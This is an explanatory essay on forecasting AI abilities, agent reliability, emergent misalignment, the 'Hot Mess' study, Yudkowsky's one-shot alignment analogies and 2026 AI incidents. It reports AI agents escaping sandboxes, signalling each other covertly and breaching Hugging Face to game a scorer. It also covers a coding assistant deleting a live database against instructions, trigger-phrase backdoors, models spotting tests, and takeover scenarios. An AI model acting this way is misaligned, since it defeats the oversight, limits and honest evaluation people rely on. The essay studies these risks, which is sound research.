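Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition, where versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters or fewer got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and his colleagues thought the combination was awkward for policy, because predictable progress encourages companies to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the effects of releasing them.

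In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called the abilities gained in such jumps "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. They concluded that nobody can predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by how researchers score models. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% when p is 0.5 to about 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Scoring only whole answers therefore shows almost no success and then a sudden jump, even if accuracy on each digit improves steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how measures such as exact match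 jump while the probabilities of individual tokens change smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models just by choosing a suitable measure.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, objects that some smooth measures don't measure the ability being tested. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that always chooses the first option with certainty scores 1.5 on average, if the right answers are spread evenly. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The score could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 before the model gains the ability, which might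 still appear suddenly.

Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they redefined an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that changing the measure doesn't remove the jumps in performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

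Schaeffer seems right about many of the early examples, but wrong if the claim is that every jump disappears under a better measure. Even where he is right, a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know in advance which one to track. People worried about a dangerous ability also tend to care whether the whole answer is correct, since a hacking program that is 90% correct may not work.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) gives another reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. A model gets a question right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the few wrong options will change as models grow, and these can rise or fall.

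Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. The details of the test also mattered. One set of common-sense questions gave a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

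Researchers at Apple got better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from computing power with the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 50%, for example, ten times the computing power would take it to about 71% and another ten times to about 84%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to cheaper models and used it for models with up to 6.7 times the training budget. The average error across twelve tests was 2 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

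For most planning purposes this is accurate enough. But they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how fast an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when a new ability will appear, which Wei and colleagues said nobody could predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance reliably as an unsolved problem.

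People have also forecast test scores by judgement, and the best-known forecasts were too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. A few missed forecasts don't show that experts always guess low, but anyone relying on these forecasts would have had less time to prepare than they expected.

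### Single answers

Users can't work out from a model's test score which of its answers will be wrong. They can often guess which questions a person will get right or wrong. For example, someone who can multiply four-digit numbers in their head can be trusted to add two-digit ones.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that this kind of guess fails for language models. They tested three families of models on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the errors with how hard people found each question. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Larger models trained to follow instructions improved mostly on the hard questions. They also declined fewer questions and gave more answers that were wrong but plausible, and people who checked these answers often accepted them.

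Later work has looked at agents, which are models that use tools and take a series of actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They gave each agent every task five times and measured its consistency on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

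Rabanser and colleagues had removed the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the settings allowed it. Some variation remained because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. One changed word early in a task can change everything after it, so developers who rerun an AI from the same starting point can't assume it will behave the same way unless they also control the hardware.

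An unreliable agent would be less of a problem if it could warn its user. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, then assessed the answers for calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it reports 70% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably, but an agent that succeeds on 70% of all tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% every time, which doesn't help anyone find the failures. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

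The newest models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and most violations were minor. These results are encouraging evidence that a property of a model can be predicted, but they are not a guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Their study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each, and another AI model judged the violations.

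### Conduct in new conditions

These studies all tested models on roughly the kind of work their developers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came across a much stranger change, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

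The insecure code alone did not cause this. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples to teach a class, the model's other behaviour stayed normal. In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only if the request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave the disturbing answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

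Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. Follow-up work has made the effect easier to understand. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice instead of code, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI found a pattern inside the affected model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and restored normal behaviour with a few hundred examples of good conduct. The failure was recoverable and happened in a laboratory, and researchers could look for it in advance only after it had first surprised them.

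Testing more widely would help, provided that models behave the same way in tests as in use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found in the same year that among 15 openly available models, the internal signs of this ability grew with model size along a power law. If this trend holds, developers can predict that larger models will be better at recognising tests.

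A good test result is weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test. Recognising a test isn't misconduct, and the model may behave equally well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has bad goals. A model with good goals always passes their test, and one with bad goals passes only 5% of the time if it doesn't know it is being tested. After a pass, the chance of bad goals falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose that a model with bad goals recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It passes 81% of the time, and after a pass the chance of bad goals falls only to about 8%.

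### Erratic errors and consistent ones

Betley's altered model still gave acceptable answers to most questions. A model that goes wrong may consistently pursue the wrong result, or it may just be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes to models' errors, and whether the balance changes as models improve. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

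They used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose you weigh yourself many times on a faulty scale. If it always shows 3 kilograms too much, all the error is bias. If it is right on average but typically off by 3 kilograms in either direction, all the error is variance. The average squared error is 9 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of this error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

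The two kinds of failure call for different protection. Averaging many readings corrects the second scale but not the first. Running an AI several times and comparing the results would catch many erratic mistakes, but a consistent mistake would appear in every run as a common-cause failure. Consistent errors also accumulate. Suppose that each of 10,000 actions pushes the world one unit in a random direction, forwards or backwards. The pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 100 units. If each action pushes only a tenth of a unit but always the same way, the total is 1,000. A system seeking power would gain it through many actions that all led towards it, which an erratic system would be unlikely to manage.

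A consistent error is easier to find, however, because a single fair test may reveal it, while a rare random error may not appear in thousands of tests. This advantage disappears if the system recognises that it is being tested. An erratic system can still do irreversible harm if one bad action is enough. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. In a summary of the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

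They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question to separate a model's typical answer from the variation around it.

Their clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. The inconsistency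 may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument may be able to make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one can.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger versions of Qwen3 erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

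Hägele and colleagues combined groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell as the formula predicts. For example, if the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, the total error is 5, and 80% of it is variance. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.25, so the error falls to 1.25, of which 20% is variance. The researchers note that an agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

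They concluded that advanced systems doing complex tasks are likely to fail in inconsistent ways, which don't correspond to any stable goal.

### Criticism of the study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay posted soon after the study came out, argues that the definition of incoherence can't support this conclusion. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever errs, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. Under this definition, a superintelligence that completely dominated people could count as less coherent than they are, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

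Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers on the study, replied that such a model would still be much better to face. If a system pursued a goal nobody trained into it, he would prefer that the goal vary between copies and over time. That preference is reasonable, but how much of a model's error on science questions comes from variance is poor evidence about whether its goals vary, since a person can make inconsistent errors in arithmetic and still want the same thing for forty years.

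The essay also argues that the study emphasises its results selectively. In tests of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to two other results in which greater intelligence went with less consistent errors. One was the experiment with small networks. The other was a survey of opinion, in which people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and coherence. The essay objects to the network experiment as well, because the smaller networks missed the target through lack of ability. Carlsmith's term for this is a failure of competence, so their bias is weak evidence about misaligned goals.

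The critic also objects that the study assumes AI systems don't scheme. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about a result that people didn't want. That requires researchers to be able to observe the result. The study measures errors on tasks with known right answers, such as exam questions, which a schemer trying to look aligned would have every reason to answer correctly. The summary acknowledges that the need for known answers limits what the method can reveal about hidden goals.

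Hägele and colleagues also argue that nobody should expect a language model to pursue one goal consistently unless developers work hard to make it do so, because only a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems do. The essay replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this but says that each such property takes work to train. Companies are working hard to build agents that can carry out long projects, which an agent can't finish if it keeps forgetting its purpose. It remains unclear whether training will make such agents consistent before it gives them the right goal.

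Members of the team accepted part of the criticism. They revised the summary to say that the relationship between intelligence and the consistency of errors is inconsistent. A later version of the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* changed an AI's "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", which makes clear that the measure is about mistakes.

The study also leaves out the danger that worried Wiener, a machine given the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the training objective matched what people wanted as closely as possible. If developers specify the wrong objective, a more capable system will pursue it more reliably. The researchers expect this kind of bias to dominate as other errors shrink, so they recommend more work on badly specified goals.

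Sohl-Dickstein justifies extrapolating from present models to superintelligence by pointing to scaling laws, which have often held from toy systems up to the largest models. He expects such measurements to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments can. The record since 2020 supports extrapolating loss, a single quantity that developers measure in the same way at every model size. It gives much less support for extrapolating performance on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues found a predictable curve for 39% of the tasks they examined, and the trend in Sohl-Dickstein's own study changes direction between easy and hard questions. Extending that trend to a superintelligence would also mean assuming that it carries over from models that have never been in a position to take over. No model in these studies had enough power to show whether a superintelligence would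 act incoherently or relentlessly pursue one wrong goal, so people who expect either outcome can accept all of the measurements.

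## Space probes, reactors and wars as models for AI failure, 2025–2026

Nobody can safely test what an AI system would do once it is able to take over, so people who disagree about this often argue by analogy with other technologies. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that present training methods give an AI goals its makers didn't choose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone. To explain why engineers would probably fail to prevent this, they compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, all of which good engineers have gotten wrong.

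Engineers can repair a space probe before launch, but they can't reach it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will be in a similar position at the first critical try and must have every fix in place by then. In computer security, designers also face an opponent who searches for an unusual input they overlooked.

The reactor comparison adds speed and narrow margins. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, so the power grows exponentially if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. Operators can control this only because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds after the split. Suppose a generation takes a thousandth of a second. If each one is 0.1% larger than the last, the growth depends on these late neutrons, and the power takes roughly 40 seconds to double. At 1%, the power can grow without them, and it increases about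 thirtyfold every second.

Yudkowsky took these comparisons further in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026. He had already accepted in *AGI Ruin* that people could experiment on weaker AI systems first, and he was tired of hearing the point repeated. He answers that such measures counter the difficulty without removing it. In the same way, wings keep an aeroplane in the air, but it still has weight and falls if they stop working.

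### Viking 1 and the repair channel

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. NASA had planned for it to work for 90 days, and it lasted more than six years. Nobody could visit it to make repairs, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. As the battery aged, they sent an update on 11 November 1982 that was meant to end each discharge at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a second update to correct the first. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

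Yudkowsky writes that the Viking 1 lander's antenna was no longer pointing at the orbiter, but NASA had shut down the orbiter in 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. This doesn't affect his point that a repair channel can fix almost any fault except one in the channel itself. One reader asked why the engineers hadn't caught their mistake by testing on a replica. Emergency repairs often leave little time for testing, and another reader answered that this one did, because a battery of that kind doesn't survive running completely flat.

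For an AI system, the repair channel is the developers' ability to retrain it or switch it off. The analogy holds well here, but it may understate the danger, because a misaligned AI might have a reason to resist retraining, whereas the lander's software had no reason to disable its own antenna.

But Viking 1 is an odd example of failure. It worked for about 25 times as long as NASA had planned, and its repair channel was useful for most of that time. It was also the first American attempt to land on Mars, so its engineers succeeded at something very difficult on the first critical try.

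### Mars Observer, Chernobyl and the limits of testing

NASA lost Mars Observer, an $813 million project, in August 1993 after an eleven-month flight. Investigators never established the cause for certain. Their best guess was that small amounts of propellant vapour had leaked past valves during the flight and collected in the fuel lines, where they eventually reacted and burst a pipe. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but the investigators placed it slightly earlier, when the spacecraft was pressurising its fuel tanks for the burn. Controllers had turned off its transmitters during that step to protect them, so nobody received any data about the failure.

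Yudkowsky points out that NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber, and knew all the relevant physics. That was enough to get the spacecraft nearly all the way to Mars, but not enough to prevent its failure, because no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

The official investigation gives him more support than he mentions. The investigators criticised NASA for relying too much on hardware and procedures from satellites in Earth orbit. Such a satellite usually pressurises its tanks soon after launch, so vapour has little time to build up. Most of what engineers had learned from satellites applied to the Mars mission, but they failed to notice that this did not. As with the lithium in Castle Bravo, they could have calculated the danger if they had thought of it.

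Yudkowsky also mentions Chernobyl, where operators were running a safety test on 26 April 1986 to see whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The reactor had spent hours at reduced power, which let xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, build up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the cooling water also absorbs neutrons, so when some of it boils away, the power rises and more water boils. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down into the core, but graphite sections at their lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power further. The reactor exploded within seconds.

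The designers of the RBMK had a written theory of why it wouldn't explode, and Yudkowsky thinks AI companies have nothing as good. A reader with knowledge of Russian nuclear engineering added the correction that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how an RBMK could explode in just these conditions. The authorities thought the technical solution was too expensive for such a risk, the reader said, so the manuals prohibited operators from getting close to those conditions. But the control panel didn't display the key value, the reactivity margin, which a computer in another building had to calculate. This account fits a 1983 test at another plant, in which Soviet engineers saw the shutdown rods raise the power.

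Chernobyl is better evidence about ignored warnings than about surprises, because some people had predicted the failure and nobody acted properly on the prediction. It is also an example of the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow, and, as with Viking 1, a corrective measure made the problem worse.

Both comparisons leave out a difficulty that AI developers may face. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described it in a reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a space capsule whose software contained a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when live astronauts were aboard. Many other calculations depended on this variable, and nobody could read the code. Real rockets don't work like this, so a dummy of the right weight can take an astronaut's place in a test. But an AI that can recognise tests may behave differently in them, and Kokotajlo considers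 this a huge difference between alignment and nearly every other kind of engineering.

### The Maginot Line and what counts as one try

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, in 1929. Zabecki, in *Maginot Line*, explains that the French had learned from the First World War that defenders lost fewer men than attackers, and believed that their country couldn't endure such losses again. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes, a forest that the line didn't cover. According to Yudkowsky, French commanders expected the crossing to take at least three days and probably a week, enough time to bring up troops. German tanks reached the river Meuse, on the far side, in about two and a half days, close to the 60 hours that a French exercise had predicted in 1938 and the high command had disregarded.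 Germany conquered France and the Low Countries in six weeks, although CEPA, an American policy institute, notes that the Allies had more tanks and about as many men.

Yudkowsky uses this example to explain that many small tries can add up to one large one. He imagines a French official who denies that France has only one chance, because French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times and no single death will lose the war. This is the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. France could withstand the loss of soldiers, and even of some battles, but not of the war. The official also says the invasion will be gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another. The battalions did cross that way, but France had no time to study the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

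Several readers thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood what the line was for. One quoted the historian Bret Devereaux, whose series *Collections* (2021) explains that France built fortresses before both world wars to close off some routes and shape an enemy's attack. On this view, the line was meant to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army would meet them. According to World History Encyclopedia, however, French planners thought an attack through neutral Belgium unlikely and hoped that the Belgians and their allies would stop one. Devereaux's account fits the Allies' actions in 1940 better, because they sent their best troops north into Belgium.

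If Devereaux is right, the Maginot Line worked as intended and France lost anyway, because the German army found the weak point between the forts and the troops in Belgium. That is arguably a better model of AI failure than a wall that fell down, because a safeguard can work perfectly and still not stop an opponent who goes around it. Another reader, RedMan, gave the example of Eben-Emael, which RedMan calls the hardest part of the Maginot Line, though it was a separate Belgian fort. Its defenders were ready for a different kind of attack, and German troops captured it by landing on it in gliders and using a new type of explosive.

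But the defeat was less final than the one Yudkowsky fears. The Allies liberated France four years later. NASA flew copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments on another probe, which reached Mars in 1997. Soviet engineers modified the other RBMK reactors, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. History can show why people often fail when they get one chance, but since humanity has survived every past disaster, it can't show that a superintelligence would leave people only one chance.

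### Whether a single chance means likely defeat

A reader called Steve pointed out in the discussion that Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked. One side often wins a war that neither can repeat, so having a single chance doesn't make defeat likely. Steve thinks a big difference between practice and the real event makes failure likely, as does a task that is hard in itself. An army only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy to win a war, but a space probe has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum, and one failed part can destroy it. Steve thinks alignment is more like the space probe, so he agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but doesn't think it comes from having only one chance.

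Another reader noted that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 40% of games has only about a 32% chance of winning a best-of-five match. If people were the weaker side against a superintelligence, they might therefore prefer that it also had only one chance. But if an attempt to take over failed without anyone noticing, the AI could try something else, whereas people might not survive their first failure. One optimistic reader guessed that an AI might get between ten and a thousand attempts, and still thought this was far fewer than people usually assume.

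Yudkowsky also argues that, however many tries they get, good engineers succeed partly because they know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that safely reversed ageing would refuse, because science has no adequate theory of what the finished virus would look like. NASA's careful procedures can only turn a good design into a working machine, and here there would be no design to start from. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

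He anticipates the reply that developers have recipes that work, and answers that medieval alchemists had many recipes too. He grants that metallurgists are a politer comparison, since they made useful alloys for centuries without knowing the crystal structure of metals. This concession suggests that people can make reliable things by trial and error, without a deep theory, as long as they stay close to what they have tried. But a smith whose sword breaks can forge another, so the example gives little support for relying on recipes when the first serious failure is fatal.

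Yudkowsky illustrates how naive he thinks the AI companies are by imagining a team of engineers who think that fitting an antenna for software updates has solved the problem of reaching a probe. He says it would be crazy to give them even a 10% chance of landing one. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, put the chance at about 0.3%. He got this figure by multiplying a 6–12% chance that a talented but naive team could build a working upper stage for the rocket by a 2–4% chance that it could build a working lander. These numbers are educated guesses, one of them based on an estimate from ChatGPT. He noted that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites often built by universities, either never made contact or failed within days, and that landing on Mars or the Moon is much harder. Wagner was more hopeful about AI. He complained that Yudkowsky had ignored perhaps the main hope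 of thoughtful optimists, that AI systems slightly better than humans could do much of the alignment research.

### How much the cases can settle

The argument about transfer continued in the comments under the essay. Yudkowsky argued that people may learn little from safe tests. If you lend someone ten dollars, he said, you can't find out whether they would steal a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten and wait for a chance to take the billion.

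Other readers had been debating Sam Marks's earlier criticism of Yudkowsky, and Marks replied that the essay hadn't changed his mind. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but thinks the chance of disaster at each level of AI ability depends heavily on what people have first done with weaker systems, such as studying how they fail, using them for research and strengthening the world's defences. A reader called Ryan agreed that the disagreement was about quantities and that the essay offered no way to estimate them. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that he had always asked whether people would learn *enough* before the critical try, and that Christiano had wrongly portrayed him as denying they could learn *anything*.

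Both sides have a point, but Yudkowsky's cases aren't enough to show which is right. He chose them because they were failures, so they show only that good engineers sometimes miss an important difference between a test and the real thing. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to count the successes too, including the Viking landings and the first trip to the Moon. They would then have to decide which of these projects AI most resembles. Kokotajlo suggested that being a "first try" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was close to one extreme, and an eleventh flight in a capsule identical to ten successful ones is close to the other. He places superintelligence fairly near the first rocket, while someone who expects each AI model to differ only slightly from the last would place it nearer the capsule.

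Gradual progress helps only if developers can detect the danger along the way. Steve gave the example of physicists who fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so they first test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. If ignition happens only above some threshold, every test below it will go well and reveal nothing. The tests would be useful if the physicists also measured how close each explosion came to igniting the air. AI developers similarly need a measurement of weak systems that would warn them about strong ones.

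Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help build the next, and any of them could go wrong. He would give people about a two-thirds chance of surviving one such try if the only other problem were ordinary overconfidence. With two independent tries, the chance of surviving both falls to 4/9, or about 44%. Taking into account secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep to their present plans. The two-thirds is a guess, and the tries might not be independent, since a method that aligned one generation would probably help with the next.

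### Correction and drift

One reader suggested dropping the word "oneshotness" and treating the problem as one of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A system stays safe while its controller corrects it faster than it drifts off course. On this reading, Viking 1's rate of correction fell to zero when its antenna moved. Nobody corrected Mars Observer because nobody could see it drifting. France misjudged both rates, expecting a slower German advance and a faster reaction from its own army.

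This is more useful than arguing about what counts as one try, because it identifies what to measure. Suppose an error in an AI system's goals doubles every day. If developers correct it daily, each correction must remove more than half of the error for it to shrink over time. If they correct it weekly, the error grows 128-fold between corrections, and each one must remove more than 99.2% of it. An AI that sped up its own development would shorten the doubling time, and one that hid its errors would make each correction less thorough.

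Beren Millidge made the optimistic case in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly designs a better version of itself. Millidge compares fixing everything in advance to planning every movement of a car journey and then driving with your eyes closed. You would crash almost at once, but people drive safely every day by watching the road and making small adjustments. He thinks much writing about self-improving AI wrongly assumes that such adjustments would be impossible. One reader replied that rocket engineers can steer because they know the physics of the path they want, whereas nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement. Millidge's approach would also require developers to know which direction to steer an AI, measure its goals, and keep the ability to correct it.

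Another reader questioned whether misalignment would lead to a takeover at all. People can probably correct a misaligned system that just cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically, but they may get only one chance with one that schemes to seize power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first system able to take over is misaligned. If one misaligned system in ten would try to seize power, the chance of an attempt is 5%, but if nine in ten would, it is 45%. Yudkowsky accepts that people can imagine mild errors and insists that this doesn't affect his warning about severe ones. He is right about the warning, but the probability of disaster still depends on how common severe errors are. Even a failed takeover could be catastrophic, since, as one reader pointed out, an AI could kill everyone with a virus and then fail to keep itself running.

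### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had instead compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to discover its faults and make rules for it.

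They also think people should worry more about how much power an AI has than about how intelligent it is. They expect people to demand that an AI do well at unimportant work before trusting it with anything serious. Developers can also limit an AI's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs, and these measures can help even if it is misaligned. They recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from failures, including those nobody foresaw.

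If they are right, the comparison with a space probe fails because an AI can be deployed gradually. Mars Observer had to go straight from the test chamber to deep space, but a company does not have to give an AI control of a power grid as soon as it passes its tests. The company can let the AI advise the engineers for a year, then control one substation, and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

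Yudkowsky answers this directly with his example of the ten dollars. A system that wanted power would behave well at the substation because people were deciding whether to give it control of the grid. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as speculative, and would guard against it with the same layers of monitoring and restricted access. A gradual handover protects people well against incompetent systems, whose faults soon show, but much less against competent systems with bad goals.

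Kokotajlo's account also suggests that slow adoption may not help at the critical moment. In the case he fears most, an AI runs the research at the company that built it and takes control there first. It would not have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt it, and competition would push the company to trust it quickly. But the AI would still need some way to turn research inside the company into power outside it. If that required new factories, a lot of money and many people's help, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow it down too.

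The two views lead to opposite advice about how many organisations should build advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting it to a few developers would create single points of failure. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of a serious accident, so that with ten developers the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10%. If an accident harms only the developer's own customers, society is probably better off with ten developers than with one, because the other nine can keep working and learn from it. But if a single accident could spread to everyone, having ten developers makes the disaster almost ten times as likely.

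## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about recoverable failure

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations. In June one got into a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and in July Anthropic disclosed breaches involving its models. The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the easiest to study because OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and a group of outside researchers both published long accounts of it.

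### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with each other. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the problems came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

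According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and then a way through the store to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

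The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

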